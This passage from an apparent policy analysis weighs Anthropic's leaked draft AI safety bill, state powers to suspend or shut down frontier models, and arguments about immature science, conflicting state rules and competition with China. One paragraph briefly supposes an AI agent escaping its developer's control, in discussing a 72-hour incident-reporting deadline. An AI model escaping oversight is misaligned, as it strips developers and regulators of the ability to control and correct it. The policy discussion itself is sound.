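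The clause that most alarmed critics listed another power states would lose: suspending a model because it threatens an imminent catastrophe. Hashim read the draft as taking this power away. Wiblin noticed that the clause was not connected to the section that overrides state law, so states would have kept the power under the draft as written. He thought this was a drafting mistake, because the clause would otherwise have no purpose.

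Eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order barring the company from further testing of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. A completed version of the clause might have blocked that request.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied publicly that the draft put ideas from the June framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not contain everything Anthropic wanted in law. He conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). He said Anthropic would rewrite it to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He also said that the damage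 thresholds came from California's law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

Cimino compared the process for stopping models to the one for urgent dangers at work, where courts can act quickly. He said the power needed protection against abuse, but the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, replied that even under workplace safety law the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer, and that the possible harm from advanced AI is much greater and may be irreversible.

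Cimino's concession also did not resolve the main complaint. As Wiblin pointed out, a state that may require a shutdown switch still cannot order anyone to use it. When he commented, Anthropic had not offered to let states stop training or releases themselves.

Anthropic had reasons to distrust the federal government. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock accepted that someone who took safety seriously might limit emergency powers that a hostile president could misuse. But that is a much better argument for a check by a judge than for removing the states. Wiblin suggested letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court, which would keep the judge and prevent a commerce secretary from protecting a favoured company by doing nothing.

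In early November, Baker Botts still described the bill as an early, private draft. Anthropic may yet propose something stronger, and Cimino said the company was working on stricter incident reporting and on ways to stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators. For now, the draft shows how much government power Anthropic was willing to propose in private after a summer of public warnings.

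### Is the science too young?

Companies have often told lawmakers that it is too early to regulate because researchers do not yet understand AI well enough. The strongest version of this argument is that early rules could create false confidence. If nobody knows which tests predict danger, a law may require the wrong ones, developers will work on passing them, and the public will trust the results.

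The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, relied on methods that do not exist yet. The institute criticized OpenAI for listing obligations without saying what had to come first.

In her 2024 opening statement, Helen Toner answered the argument by restating it. She said the companies were admitting that they had no good science of how their systems work or how to prevent massive harm, while profit and competition drove their decisions, and then promising to be "extra, extra safe". She thought waiting was not an option because billions of dollars were going into the technology and it affected hundreds of millions of people.

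Toner's reply is a good answer to anyone who asks the public to trust the companies instead. Ignorance about a product is normally a reason for its maker to go slowly, but the companies had cited it mainly as a reason for lawmakers to go slowly. Still, Toner did not show that any particular rule would work. Disclosure and whistleblower protection are useful even if the tests are poor. The institute's criticism applies more to the outside audits she wanted, which is presumably why she also asked for research funding.

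By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both stopped saying it was too early for binding rules. The remaining question was who should update the rules. Lehane wanted regulation that could evolve. Under Anthropic's draft, Congress would have had to make nearly every change, because the Commerce Department could not have set standards for evaluators or defined a safe model. That is a serious defect if the science is changing fast.

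### Do state rules conflict?

A developer usually releases the same model across the whole country, so the strictest state can in effect set the rules for everyone. A company that operates nationwide also has to follow each state's bills, definitions and deadlines. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that a national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035.

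Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which the association expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use to lawmakers in judging the cost of safety rules for a handful of very large developers.

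Those rules are more alike than the word "patchwork" suggests. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, finds an emerging consensus across California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. The details differ, but a company can still comply when one state is stricter than another. California allows 15 days to report most critical incidents and New York allows 72 hours, so a company that reports within 72 hours can meet both deadlines. The companies would have a stronger case if one state required something that another prohibited.

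State regulation does have drawbacks. Ten states could each demand a separate audit of the same model, and few of them have staff who could judge the results. A federal law could fix that, but it matters what states would give up in return. The Frontier Act grew out of a House draft, the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it worse than nothing as written, because it would override so many state laws.

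In 2025, Anthropic backed California's SB 53 rather than wait for Congress. In November 2026, Trahan proposed a federal minimum that would leave stricter state laws in place. This would protect the public if Congress set the standard too low, but it would not give the industry the single set of rules it wants.

### Would China gain?

Developers and their allies also argue that American rules bind only American companies. They say that if the rules slow those companies enough, Chinese laboratories will build the most capable systems, and the United States will have less influence over how those systems are built. On this view, even a good safety law could make the world less safe.

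Senator Hawley said at the 2024 hearing that many witnesses had cited competition with China to the subcommittee, usually to suggest that Congress should do little or nothing. He asked Toner why she disagreed. She said the competition was an important consideration, but that people used it as "an all-purpose excuse to not regulate". She added that China already regulated its own AI companies quite heavily and was struggling to keep up with the United States, with a weak economy and limited access to advanced chips because of American export controls.

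Toner added that regulation need not slow innovation. Surveys had found that people were less likely to use a product if its description mentioned AI, so light rules that increased trust might help companies sell more.

Her account of China has held up only in part. Four months after the hearing, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model strong enough that OpenAI tightened its security in response, so China was closer behind than she had implied. Chinese regulation is also an imperfect comparison, because much of it covers what chatbots and recommendation systems show the public rather than how laboratories develop new models.

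The argument about trust is even weaker, because hundreds of millions of people use AI even if they tell surveys they distrust it. Her reply works best for the measures she proposed, such as disclosure and whistleblower protection, which would take little time away from research. It works less well for a licence that delays a release by months, or for Kokotajlo's later proposal to move most computing power away from automating AI research. Anyone who wants the stricter measures has to accept some risk of losing ground to China, or get China to agree to similar limits.

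The companies' case has a weakness too, because they rarely say how much a particular rule would slow them down. A 72-hour deadline for reporting an escaped agent would barely slow a company like OpenAI, so Chinese competition is no reason to oppose it. Toner also told Hawley that staff at several companies had asked for outside limits to relieve them of market pressure, in words to the effect of "please help us slow down". Much of that pressure comes from competition between American developers, and Congress could bind them all at once.
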